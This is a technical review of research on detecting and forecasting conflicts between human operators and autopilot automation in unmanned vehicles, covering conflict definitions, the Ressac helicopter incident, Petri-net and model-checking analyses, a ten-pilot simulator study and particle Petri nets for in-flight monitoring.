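# Detecting and forecasting conflicts between operators and automation in unmanned vehicles

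## What a conflict between operator and automation is

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot or boat with nobody on board to steer it. A person at a control station and software on the vehicle usually share control. The operator may be a few hundred metres away or on another continent, and the software may be a simple autopilot or a planner that chooses its own route. Most of the time the two work towards the same goal, but occasionally they work against each other, and neither the operator's screen nor the software flags the conflict. Since the early 2000s, researchers in aviation psychology, robotics and control engineering have tried to build systems that detect these conflicts during a mission or predict them.

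### Two agents and one vehicle

*What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2012) treats the operator and the automation as two agents acting on one physical system. Much of the early work on the subject comes from ONERA and ISAE, the French aerospace research laboratory and engineering school where the three worked. The automation agent is the autopilot, or whichever onboard functions plan and decide. Events that neither agent controls, such as a failure, also act on the vehicle. The autopilot is called an agent because it changes some of its own modes (the settings that fix what it is doing, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a given rate) without the pilot's consent, and sometimes despite the pilot's actions.

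All this holds for an airliner as well, but the operator of an unmanned vehicle is not on board. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, points out that a remote pilot cannot hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire or feel turbulence, and depends almost entirely on visual displays. One pilot he quotes noticed a stuck throttle only after the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past its commanded altitude; in a cockpit, the pilot said, you can feel the airplane levelling off. Nobody has worked out in detail how much pilots rely on such cues, according to Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs (2024), in *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility*, so it is hard to say what a display would have to replace.

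Remote control also introduces delay. A command sent from a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, and the picture of its effect takes about as long to come back. By satellite, the round trip can exceed 1,000 milliseconds, according to a 2006 source cited by Hobbs. Delays of under 100 milliseconds can already disturb a person who is trying to track a target by hand, so virtually all remotely piloted aircraft carry some automation, and their pilots mostly supervise. Some cannot be flown by hand at all. Kaliardos and colleagues note that a remote pilot may have no way to set the bank angle and may only be able to give commands to an autopilot. Delay therefore makes automation necessary, but it also means the operator takes longer to find out what the automation is doing.

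Asking operators how they are coping does not help much. In *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings* (Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots landed a simulated aircraft with a two-second delay. The workload they reported during the flight correlated at 0.42 with their distance from the correct path, compared with 0.26 and 0.19 for two questionnaires they filled in afterwards.

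The link can also fail altogether, for milliseconds or for hours. Hobbs divides such an event into three stages. First, the aircraft keeps following its last command while a timer runs. When the timer expires, the aircraft starts a lost-link procedure that the crew loaded earlier, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. In the last stage, the link returns and the pilot takes over again, though the controls may be in a different position from before. Operator and automation can come into conflict at any point in this sequence. One crew let its lost-link procedure go out of date during the flight. If the link had failed, the aircraft would have flown into terrain on the way to its next waypoint. The error was found during the handover to the next crew. Another pilot's aircraft kept turning for home at every brief interruption, so the pilot set the timer to just under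 the length of the whole mission.

In this report, a conflict is a disagreement between the operator and the automation. Air traffic controllers use the word for two aircraft that are getting too close. A remote pilot has to remain well clear of other traffic and, if that fails, avoid a collision. Both kinds of conflict can occur in one event. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) describes an experiment in a simulator of a crewed aircraft, in which a controller told pilots to level off at once because of an aircraft 600 feet above them. The autopilot began to level off, reached 176 knots, 5 knots below the speed limit, and then climbed at 1,000 feet per minute to prevent an overspeed. The pilot and autopilot were now in conflict, which created a possible conflict, in the controller's sense, with the other aircraft.

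### Three kinds of conflict

Pizziol and colleagues (2012) define a conflict as the execution of actions that are incoherent at the level of the whole system, where one action tends to take the system to a state Sa and another tends to take it to a different state Sb. Each action can make sense within its own agent's plan. For example, climbing is a reasonable way to lose speed, and levelling off is a reasonable response to traffic overhead. Under their definition, incoherent actions count as a conflict only if the actions or their consequences matter, for example to the mission or to safety. A ten-foot difference between operator and autopilot over cruising altitude does not need an alarm. This condition is sensible, but someone has to decide beforehand how much difference matters, and the answer may change with the vehicle and the phase of flight.

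They then sort conflicts by cause, with an aircraft as the example each time.

- In a **physical conflict** the goals are independent, but the agents need the same limited resource. One agent wants a certain rate of climb and the other a certain rate of turn, and the engine may not have enough thrust for both.
- In a **knowledge conflict** the goals agree and the information does not. Both agents are steering for 5,000 feet. One estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet, the other at 4,000.
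- In a **logical conflict** the goals themselves contradict each other. The aircraft is at 4,000 feet; one agent is to take it up to 6,000 and the other down to 2,000.

Each type of conflict calls for a different remedy. Agents in a physical conflict have to share the resource, and those in a logical conflict have to find a trade-off, while a knowledge conflict should end once both agents have the correct altitude information. The knowledge and logical examples look the same at the controls, because in both, one agent commands a climb and the other a descent. The physical example may not show up at the controls, because a command to climb and a command to turn do not oppose each other. A system that compares only commands can therefore detect a conflict in two of the three cases, but it cannot distinguish which remedy applies.

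Most of the work on vehicles deals with knowledge conflicts, especially those that follow an automation surprise, when the automation behaves in a way the operator did not expect and does not understand. Hobbs reports a mild case in which a pilot put an aircraft into a holding pattern and it turned the opposite way from the one intended, then did so again after the pilot overrode it. A more alarming case occurred in 2011 with ONERA's research helicopter Ressac. A conflict can also exist without surprise, because it is a condition of the operator and vehicle together, and the operator may not have noticed it.

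### Other definitions, and the operator who is right

In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) define an agent X as being in conflict with an agent Y when one of Y's goals prevents X from achieving one of its own. This definition covers situations in which the agents' actions have not yet collided. It is also directional, since X can be in conflict with Y without Y being in conflict with X. Taken strictly, though, it fits the knowledge conflict badly, because a wrong altitude reading can get in the way of two agents that both aim for 5,000 feet, even though neither agent's goal blocks the other's.

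A third definition comes from the process industries. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines "human-AI conflict" as a difference between human and AI in the observation, interpretation or action of one or more variables. Wen uses "AI" broadly enough to include a control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator. An advantage of this definition is that the difference can be calculated. If x_A is the automation's value for a variable and x_H is the human's, the distance is d = |x_A − x_H|, which is 2,000 feet for the two altitude estimates above. For several variables Wen uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and there are matching measures for interpretation and action. The probability of a conflict rises with d until it reaches 1, its severity is e^d − 1, and the risk is the product of the two. With d in feet the severity would be impractically large,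 so someone has to rescale each variable first, and the result depends heavily on the scale they choose. Wen also acknowledges that x_H is hard to obtain because human decision-making remains a black box.

*From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent definition and adds the requirement that a conflict persist over time. It defines a conflict state as a *sustained* misalignment, typically in goals, constraints, estimates of intent or control commands. Varga and colleagues have tried their method only in simulation.

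The three older definitions give different results in an invented case. A drone is holding its planned altitude. The operator sees a crane on the camera picture that is missing from the drone's map and commands a climb, but the altitude hold pushes the drone back down. The operator is acting deliberately and is right. Under the action-based definition, this is a serious conflict for as long as the altitude hold resists. It ends when the operator switches the hold off, because only one agent is then acting. Under the goal-based definition, the conflict runs both ways at first. After the switch, the operator can clear the crane, but the automation still has a target altitude that the operator's goal keeps out of reach, so half of the conflict remains although nothing is wrong any more. Under Wen's definition, a difference in observation persists until somebody adds the crane to the map. The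 severity formula also gives an odd result, because the score rises as the operator climbs more firmly away from the crane and the two commands move further apart.

The override is therefore a conflict under all three definitions, regardless of who is right. That is acceptable in a definition, but it becomes dangerous if a system treats every conflict it detects as an operator's mistake. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, which deals with arrangements where person and machine act on the controls together, classifies conflicts as undesirable when the human is right and desirable when the machine is right, since the machine's resistance then warns or corrects the operator. Justified interventions by operators are not rare. Kaliardos and colleagues report that in conventional airline-type cockpits, pilots step in to manage aircraft malfunctions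 on 20% of normal flights. Many of these interventions will involve no conflict with the automation, so the figure is not an estimate of how often operators rightly override it, but it is evidence against assuming that the operator is at fault.

In practice, the action-based and goal-based definitions work best together. A human-machine conflict then exists when the actions of operator and automation push the vehicle towards different states, or when the goal of one blocks the goal of the other, in a way that matters to the mission or to safety. The crane case is a conflict while the altitude hold opposes the climb, but not once the drone is safely climbing, because the remaining difference no longer matters.

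Authority determines whose command should prevail. Tessier and Dehais define it relative to a resource, such as the vehicle's navigation. X has authority over the resource with respect to Y if X can control it to the detriment of Y. Authority comes in degrees, and when one agent gains some, the other loses some. It can change hands as planned, but it can also do so unexpectedly, such as when an operator notices a failure and takes over, or when the automation takes over because a command would carry the aircraft outside its safe limits. Sometimes nobody has authority, for instance when an autopilot has disconnected and the crew is unaware. Wen holds that AI should not at present rank above the human, and suggests that a third person outside the system might settle disputes promptly, though near a crane there may be no time to consult one.

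### Before the flight and during it

*Conflict prediction in human-machine systems (2013)*, a thesis from ISAE, argues for finding conflicts early in the design phase, when engineers can still redesign the automation, adapt the interface or plan specific training. An on-line monitor is software that estimates the state of the operator, the vehicle and their interaction during the mission and flags conflicts as they arise. In their 2014 paper, Pizziol and colleagues call real-time detection "another challenging problem". The monitor must detect whether a particular pilot has just missed a mode change, while a designer only has to work out whether some pilot could miss it.

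Varga and colleagues argue that monitoring is still needed because designers can specify only some conflicts in advance, and the most dangerous may come from interactions that nobody modelled. But a monitor also relies on models that somebody wrote or trained beforehand, so it may miss the same interactions.

Detection flags a conflict that already exists, while forecasting flags one that will arise unless something changes. The out-of-date lost-link procedure is an example of a conflict that could be forecast, because operator and automation had not yet disagreed but the software already contained the cause of a disagreement. As early as 2005, *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots*, by Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, proposed a "prediction assistant" for airline crews. Forecasts are hard to check, however. In the 2014 simulator experiment, one pilot foresaw the unwanted climb and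 changed the aircraft's configuration to slow it down, and the climb never happened. If a warning system had prompted him to do this, its forecast would have been right, but the flight record would have contained no conflict to confirm it.

### The monitoring chain

Tessier and Dehais describe the parts that an online monitor needs, and later systems can be compared with their scheme. The simulated level-off illustrates the scheme.

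The chain begins with three kinds of measurements. Some describe the vehicle, such as its speed of 176 knots, its climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute and any alarms. Others describe the operator, such as gaze and heart rate. The rest describe the interaction between the two. In this example, the pilot's last relevant input was an order to level off.

State estimation compares these measurements with models of how the vehicle and operator should behave. The vehicle is climbing, but the pilot ordered level flight and has not corrected anything since, so the pilot probably believes the aircraft is level. Inferring that belief requires an operator model, meaning any explicit assumption or learned description of what the operator knows, attends to, intends or will do. Tessier and Dehais complain that designers tend to omit this model and treat the operator as an infallible fallback. For a real-time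 version of their method, Pizziol and colleagues assume that the pilot's understanding of the autopilot matches the manual, that the pilot may miss feedback, and that missed feedback is more likely than a slip. On those assumptions, a pilot who does nothing has probably not noticed the climb. But a pilot who has noticed it also does nothing for a few seconds while working out how to respond, and the interface records no input in either case.

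Conflict detection then checks the estimate for an inconsistent state, in this case an aircraft that is climbing while the pilot appears to think it is level. It can also look for measurements that match a known pattern of trouble, such as attentional tunnelling, in which the operator focuses so narrowly that they miss alarms. The same stage can forecast conflicts by projecting the estimate forward in time.

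On an unmanned vehicle, the operator's data originate on the ground and the vehicle's in the air, so the link between them introduces a delay. This delay hardly matters for slow conflicts over modes, because an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute gains only about 17 feet during a one-second round trip. It matters a good deal for quick movements of a control stick, where a command and a response that are a second out of step can look like disagreement when there is none.

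When a conflict arises, an authority manager decides which agent should control what. It can act on the machine, by replanning the route or reassigning control of a resource, or on the operator, through a cognitive countermeasure. This is a brief change to the interface that removes whatever the operator is fixated on and shows the missed information instead. The next round of measurements should show whether the conflict has gone. By 2012, Tessier and Dehais had tested some of these parts in experiments with a ground robot, but they left the closed loop, from on-line detection to a change of authority and back, to further work.

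## Finding possible conflicts in a model of operator and automation

A designer needs a model of the operator and automation that a computer can search to find conflicts before a vehicle flies. Pizziol and colleagues used Petri nets, a type of diagram for processes in which several things happen at once. They modeled two real automation surprises, then used the method to predict three more in an autopilot they had designed.

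### How a Petri net works

A Petri net has two kinds of node. Places, drawn as circles, stand for states, such as "autopilot engaged". Transitions, drawn as bars or boxes, stand for events that change those states, such as a pilot pressing the disconnect button. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A token in a place means that the state currently holds. The distribution of tokens over all the places, called the marking, describes the current state of the whole system.

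A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds enough tokens. Firing takes tokens out of those places and puts tokens into the places that the transition's own arrows lead to. Let M(p) be the number of tokens in place p, W(p,t) the number that transition t takes from p, and W(t,p) the number it puts there. Then t can fire when M(p) ≥ W(p,t) for every place p, and the new marking is

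M′(p) = M(p) − W(p,t) + W(t,p).

A transition with arrows from two places needs a token in both to fire, so it can model a step that two agents must take together.

In Pizziol and colleagues' nets, a transition also requires an external event, such as the vehicle reaching a waypoint, and it fires only if the tokens are in place when the event occurs. Otherwise nothing happens, and the net does not store the event for later.

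A dead transition can never fire, unlike one that is only waiting for tokens. Zouari, in *A Structure Causality Relation for Liveness Characterisation*, defines a transition as dead for a marking when no marking reachable from there allows it to fire, and a deadlock as a marking in which every transition is dead. Pizziol and colleagues use "deadlock" more loosely, for a net in which at least one transition can no longer fire, so a deadlock in their papers does not mean that the whole system has stopped.

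### The Ressac incident

ONERA's Ressac was an unmanned helicopter based on a Yamaha RMax. In July 2011 its team was testing the onboard planner and had not set out to study surprises. One pilot worked at the ground control station and another in the field. A third, the safety pilot, could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation. About a dozen other people were following the plan or doing other jobs. The software could not detect the position of the safety pilot's switch.

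Ressac was to fly in three phases, first to waypoint alpha, then to beta, and then to gamma. One side of the incident's Petri net represents the software, and the other represents the crew's procedure, meaning what the ground pilot's interface shows and what the safety pilot can do. When Ressac reaches alpha on a normal flight, the software's token moves from Phase 1 to Phase 2 and a message goes to the ground station. The message moves the procedure's token to Phase 2 as well, but only if the procedure is in its normal autopilot state.

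Then it began to rain. The safety pilot took over to land the helicopter and unintentionally flew it over alpha on the way.

| Event | Who is flying | Phase in the software | Phase in the crew's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ressac heads for alpha | Software | 1 | 1 |
| Rain starts and the safety pilot takes over | Safety pilot | 1 | 1 |
| The helicopter passes over alpha | Safety pilot | 2 | 1 |
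| Rain stops and the safety pilot hands back control | Software | 2 | 1 |

The software registered the waypoint and moved on to Phase 2. Its message had no effect because the procedure that received it was in the emergency state. When the rain stopped and the plan resumed, Ressac set off for beta instead of finishing the leg to alpha, as the crew expected. Nobody on the team understood what it was doing, and the crew took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic.

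In the net, the crew's procedure can leave Phase 1 only when the message about alpha arrives. The software sends that message as it leaves Phase 1, and it has already left, so the transition on the human side is dead. The next transition is also dead because it needs a token in Phase 2. The procedure stays in Phase 1 for the rest of the mission.

A reader can spot the conflict more directly from the table, because the last two columns differ. A program searching the net can do this only if someone has specified which places on the two sides should match. Pizziol and colleagues argue that listing every possible mismatch by hand is hardly feasible, although it would not take long for a plan with three phases. A search for dead transitions needs no such list, because it depends only on the arrows and tokens.

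On its own, however, the search also flags harmless dead transitions. Ressac's plan never goes back to Phase 1, so the software's transition out of Phase 1 is dead once it has fired. The transition on the human side, however, became dead without ever firing. Separating the two cases requires a further test, and in their 2014 study Pizziol and colleagues combined the search with pattern matching.

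### An altitude capture that disappeared

The second case, described by Rushby (2002) in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control told a crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a separate mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain set a climb rate of about 4,000 feet per minute, which cancelled the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

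In the Petri net, the event "target altitude reached" can lead to altitude hold by two routes. One needs a token in "capture armed" and the other needs a token in "levelling off". Both places are empty, so the event has no effect. This leaves the autopilot's side of the net stuck, whereas with Ressac the human side was stuck.

The two cases also differ in what the operators could have seen. The Ressac crew's procedure received no update, so the change of phase was a hidden transition. On the MD-88, one display window went blank and another showed the new mode. This was an unseen transition, and the captain had little chance of catching it. According to a slide titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot looked at the altimeter and the mode display first, and the mode changed while he was reaching for the control wheel. Pizziol and colleagues call missing feedback a structural deficiency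 and missed feedback a potential vulnerability, but they use the same net for both.

### The general pattern and its variants

Pizziol and colleagues used cases like these to derive a pattern that a designer can look for in other systems. One token marks the autopilot's actual state, and another marks what they call the pilot's "objective situation awareness". Pizziol and colleagues infer this awareness from the buttons the pilot has pressed and the feedback the pilot has received.

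Suppose the autopilot's and pilot's tokens both start in state S1, written (S1, S1) with the autopilot's state first. A shared transition, such as a mode change that the pilot orders, needs both tokens in S1 and moves them to (S2, S2). An automatic transition that the pilot does not see moves only the autopilot's token, giving (S2, S1). The shared transition is then dead, because it needs both tokens in S1 and only the pilot's is still there.

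The first variant covers limits on the operator's authority. The pilot changes the mode from S1 to S2, and both tokens move. The autopilot then cancels the order by returning to S1, but the pilot doesn't notice and believes the order is still in force. In an invented example, an operator orders a drone down to 100 feet, and a terrain-protection function restores the old altitude without alerting the operator.

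In the second variant, one action has a side effect. The pilot changes setting A, and both tokens for A move correctly. The same action also changes setting B in the autopilot, but the pilot's token for B does not move. For example, changing the aircraft's heading mode might also change its vertical mode.

A designer can repair this pattern by preventing the automation from making the change alone or by making sure that the operator learns of it. For Ressac, that could have meant asking the crew to confirm the new phase before the helicopter resumed its plan, or showing the phase change even during manual flight. Pizziol and colleagues add that informing the other agent has an uncertain effect when that agent is human, because people miss or misread messages.

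### Ten pilots in a simulator

For the 2014 study, the researchers designed an autopilot with features from several existing ones, modelled it as a Petri net and searched the net for the basic pattern. Three automatic transitions matched it.

The first conflict is the unwanted climb described earlier, in which the autopilot stops levelling off and climbs to avoid an overspeed. In the second, the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnects. The system cannot play two alarms at once, so the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm, and the pilot has to notice that an indicator has disappeared from the display. The third occurs during a descent close to maximum speed. The overspeed protection calls for a climb, but the target altitude is below the aircraft, so the autopilot flies level instead.

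Ten general aviation pilots then faced all three situations in a 15-minute flight. They had between 55 and 12,000 flying hours, and between 10 and 1,000 hours with automated flight decks. Before the flight, the researchers told them that abnormal situations would occur, gave them a 20-minute tutorial, and required them to recall the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice. The pilots also had an hour of training, in which they experienced, explained and recovered from each of the three problems.

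The researchers counted a conflict whenever the transition fired. They counted it as detected if the pilot took a relevant action or made a remark that showed awareness of the conflict. They counted it as solved if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of its proper path.

| Situation | Conflicts | Detected | Solved | First relevant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level flight | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 s (one pilot) |
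| Autopilot disconnects | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3–37 s (ten pilots) |
| Level flight instead of descent | 9 | 8 | 1 | 25–40 s (three pilots) |

In the first situation, the only pilot without a conflict was the one who slowed down in time. In the third, the only pilot without a conflict did not follow the speed instruction correctly and never came near the limit.

According to the study's abstract, eight pilots failed to notice the conflict in the first situation, but the table of results shows seven. The difference probably comes from participant 6. The table lists this pilot as having detected the conflict but shows no relevant action, so the evidence of detection must have been a remark during the flight. In the debriefing, all eight pilots who had flown too high, including participant 6, said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the altitude error. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy,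 but on this reading the table is based on what the pilots did in flight and the abstract on what they said afterwards. For a monitor, the in-flight evidence matters more, though a puzzled remark that the pilot later forgets is weak evidence of understanding. The abstract also reports that every pilot detected the third conflict, but the table shows eight out of nine.

The pilots' accounts help explain the differences between situations. During the first conflict they were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. During the second they were watching the altimeter because the aircraft was about to reach its target of 11,000 feet, and they saw the aircraft keep climbing. The correct response was to press the autopilot button, but five of the ten pilots took 18 seconds or more to begin a relevant action. Acting quickly did not guarantee success, since two of the three who failed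 had acted within 9 seconds. The third took 37 seconds. An aircraft climbing at the instructed 1,500 feet per minute from 10,700 feet, where the disturbance began, passes the permitted margin of 500 feet above target after 32 seconds.

Most pilots noticed the third conflict but could not make sense of it. Only one said he had understood what the autopilot was doing. The others believed it had failed, although they had explained the same behaviour correctly during training.

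This result fits the Petri net less well than it first appears. The pattern represents a pilot who has missed a change and still believes the old state holds. Seven of the nine pilots in the first situation fit that description. In the third, most could see that the aircraft had levelled off but did not know why. The analysis had identified a troublesome transition there but misidentified the problem. A louder alert might have helped in the first situation. For the third, Pizziol and colleagues suggest a message explaining that the aircraft has levelled off because its speed is too high and the selected vertical speed is inconsistent.

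A Cochran Q test, which compares yes-or-no outcomes for the same people under different conditions, gave Q = 6.4 (p < 0.05) for the share of conflicts solved. This value matches a calculation on the eight pilots who faced all three conflicts. But every pilot met the situations in the same order, and each situation at only one level of workload, so the test cannot separate the effect of the transition from the effect of when it occurred.

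The experiment also did not compare the flagged transitions with the autopilot's other automatic transitions linked to speed, which the analysis had not found certain to cause a deadlock. That comparison would have been a harder test of the method. Trained pilots clearly can fail to handle the flagged transitions, but the researchers ran no scenarios built around the others, so nobody knows whether pilots would have failed less often with those.

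### Comparing the automation with a mental model

Rushby had taken a different approach to the MD-88 case, model checking, in which software examines every state a system can reach and reports any in which a stated condition fails. He wrote one description of the autopilot and another of what a pilot might plausibly believe about it, and the software ran both through every possible order of events to check whether they ever conflicted.

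His autopilot has two variables. The pitch mode can take four values (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off and altitude hold), and the altitude capture is either armed or not. The pilot's mental model has a single variable, called ideal_capture, which is true while the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. Belief and reality agree if

ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap),

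where alt_cap is the levelling-off mode. In 0.24 seconds, on a 1990s desktop computer, the program Murφ found a sequence that breaks this condition. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears its altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. That is what happened in the simulator.

Murφ was even more useful for checking repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the flaw earlier by examining a formal specification by hand, and suggested leaving the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found a new surprise, in which selecting altitude hold disarmed a capture that the pilot would expect to remain armed. After he corrected this, Murφ found a third. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, the capture disarmed but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore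 the button during that manoeuvre, and Murφ searched all 7 reachable states without finding an error.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, and Murφ reported numerous errors. He then added a light that shows whether the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before each action. After this change, no pilot action in the model ended in a surprise. Designers can test a display this way before building it, although the test assumes that the pilot always looks at the light.

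Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined model checking with simulation to look for automation surprises early in design. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied model checking to road vehicles. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's state. Designers still have to find out which of the 52 would trouble a real driver.

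### Does the Petri net avoid a mental model?

Pizziol and colleagues object that Rushby has to assume what the pilot's mental model is. In 2012 they wrote that they make no assumption about it and take the "objective viewpoint" of what the pilot actually does. Their objection is partly justified, since nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider human models much harder to build than models of the machine or its surroundings.

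Rushby wants to find designs that violate reasonable expectations, which he would take from training material or from human factors specialists. He does not claim to know what any particular pilot thinks. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) add that models of these expectations tend to be simple. Their model of the pilot's expectations for the MD-88 has three states, while their model of the autopilot has four.

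The 2012 net of the MD-88 comes closest to doing without a mental model, because it contains only the autopilot's modes and the actions that change them. As a result, it can't identify a conflict on its own. A captain who had decided to climb through 5,000 feet could have turned the same wheel at the same moment, and the net would have become stuck in the same way. The event was a surprise because the captain believed the aircraft would stop climbing at 5,000 feet, and the evidence for that belief is the "Oops".

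By 2014 the model included a token for the pilot, which required assumptions about what the pilot knows. Pizziol and colleagues assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and the meaning of its feedback, so a pilot who perceives a change from S1 to S2 will believe the state is S2. They also assume that pilots are aware of their own actions. Under these assumptions, the pilot has a perfect mental model of the autopilot's logic but sometimes misses a state change.

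The modeller also has to decide which updates the pilot misses. In the simulator, the vertical speed turned red when the autopilot began its unwanted climb. Pizziol and colleagues judged this feedback so poor that they assumed the pilot would miss it. If they had assumed the pilot would notice it, both tokens would have moved together and the analysis would not have flagged that transition. Most pilots did miss it, but the assumption came from the researchers' knowledge of displays and pilots, not from the net.

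The two methods can lead to different remedies for the same event. If the MD-88 captain knew the autopilot's logic but missed the mode change, he needed a better warning, or a short delay before the wheel could cancel the manoeuvre. If he believed that the capture stayed armed until 5,000 feet, as in Rushby's model, he might have turned the wheel even after reading the display, and he would have needed different training or a different autopilot. The flight record fits both explanations.

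Rushby's method can represent a wrong belief about the logic only if somebody thinks of that belief and writes it down. He concedes that the method covers only a small part of human cognition and leaves out problems caused by excessive demands on attention. The pilots in the 2014 experiment said they missed the first conflict because of such demands.

### False alarms and missed conflicts

Pizziol and colleagues claim that their method produces no false positives, because it detects only situations that "may remain unsolved". The claim is reasonable for a designer, since at least three of the pilots who met each of the three transitions failed to handle it correctly, so each deserved attention. But the word "may" makes the claim very hard to disprove, because a transition that 99 pilots in 100 handled correctly would still count as a correct detection. Three examples from one specially built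 autopilot are also too few to show how many of the transitions flagged in another system would matter.

The claim does not apply to alarms in flight. The three transitions fired 28 times in the experiment, and by the researchers' scoring, the pilots detected 20 of the conflicts. An alarm at every firing would therefore often have gone to a pilot who already knew something was wrong. The pilots failed to solve 11 of the 20 conflicts they detected, so some of those alarms might still have been useful, but only if they had shown the pilot what to do.

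Pizziol and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that they find every conflict. A search of a Petri net can cover every state that the net allows, but the net contains only what its author put in. The Ressac net includes the safety pilot's accidental flight over a waypoint because this had already happened. An engineer drawing the net before it happened would have had to think of it. The software's inability to detect the safety switch was at least a known design feature, and a thorough modeller might have started from there.

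Some conflicts also do not fit the pattern. An operator may see every message but misunderstand one, or may understand everything but want something else. The second case is the logical conflict described in the previous section, where no information is missing and there may be no hidden transition to find. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* uses the same kind of diagram for a different type of conflict, over which agent is competent, available and authorised to act.

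### Why the analysis belongs to the design stage

Searching the net shows only that an operator could fall behind the automation, so it is most useful while engineers can still act on the result. Even then, they cannot always change the automation's logic. For example, an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves its safe range of speeds, because no control law can fly it there. Engineers have to rely on alerts and operator practice for that transition.

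During a mission, the tokens would have to follow one particular operator. The automation's token is easier to track than the operator's if the monitor receives every mode change and switch position. On Ressac, the monitor would have needed a signal from the safety pilot's switch, which the onboard software did not have. It would also have to put commands and events in the right order despite the radio link's delay, since the MD-88 conflict depended on a timing difference of a tenth of a second.

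The operator's token is harder to track, because a monitor in flight cannot assume, as the modeller does, that the pilot has missed a message. Pizziol and colleagues therefore proposed a version in which the pilot's token can be in several places at once, each representing a possible belief. If the pilot does something that looks like an error, the software searches back for a message that, if missed, would make the action reasonable. In the MD-88 case, that search could have begun only when the captain turned the wheel, about a thousand feet below the altitude at which he noticed the problem.

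## Tracking operator and vehicle together during a mission

A monitor in flight has to combine continuous and discrete information. An aircraft's position, speed and heading change continuously, and its sensors measure them with some error. Changes of mode and operator actions, such as button presses, are discrete events. Lesire and Tessier (2006), in *A Hybrid Model for Situation Monitoring and Conflict Prediction*, handle both in a single model called a particle Petri net. At each time step, their software estimates what the vehicle is doing and which mode it is in, then checks whether the two are compatible.

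### Particles in a Petri net

To estimate something that nobody can measure exactly, a particle filter keeps many guesses, called particles. For an aircraft, each particle is a set of values for position, speed and heading. The filter moves every particle forward using equations of motion, compares them with the next sensor reading, and gives more weight to the particles that agree with it. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, which duplicates good guesses and drops poor ones.

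In a particle Petri net, the particles are tokens in numerical places. Each numerical place has its own equations of motion, for example one set for a descent and another for a turn. A particle moves to the next place when it meets a condition, such as being more than seven nautical miles from a waypoint. Separate symbolic places hold modes and settings, and the transitions between them stand for actions by the operator or the automation. Lesire and Tessier call a token in a symbolic place a configuration. A particle and a configuration together describe one possible state of the whole system.

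Bayesian networks, which use probabilities to describe how variables depend on each other, can also track continuous and discrete variables together. Lesire and Tessier object that someone has to supply a probability for every state, even when nothing is known about it, and that merging the continuous and discrete estimates into one distribution makes it difficult to see when they contradict each other. A conflict monitor has to detect these contradictions, so it makes sense to keep the two estimates separate until the end.

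### One cycle of the method

Lesire and Tessier explain the method with the example of a thermostat that keeps the temperature between 20 and 25 °C. The temperature θ follows dθ/dt = −0.2θ + 5.4 during heating and dθ/dt = −0.1θ + 1.2 during cooling. Somebody can also switch the thermostat off, which represents an operator's action.

The cycle begins with a prediction. Suppose the thermostat is on and heating at 20 °C. The heating equation gives 20 + 1.4 = 21.4 °C one second later. But somebody may have switched the thermostat off in the meantime, so the software also uses the cooling equation, which gives 20 − 0.8 = 19.2 °C. For now, it keeps every combination of temperature and mode ("on" or "off").

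Next comes a measurement z, and each particle πᵢ receives the weight

w(πᵢ) = p(z | πᵢ) / Σⱼ p(z | πⱼ),

where p(z | πᵢ) is the probability of obtaining that measurement if particle i were correct. Dividing by the sum over all particles makes the weights add up to 1.

In the simulated run, the software started with 50 particles scattered around 22 °C. At time 1, the measured temperature was 21.567 °C and the observed mode was "on". The particle with the highest weight, at 21.581 °C, nevertheless belonged to the branch in which somebody had switched the thermostat off. This was possible because the starting temperature was uncertain. The room could have reached the measured temperature by heating for a second from about 20.2 °C or by cooling for a second from about 22.6 °C. The software therefore adds up the weights of particles in the same place. Of the ten best particles, the seven in the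 heating place had a total weight of 0.2487 and the three in the switched-off place had 0.1063.

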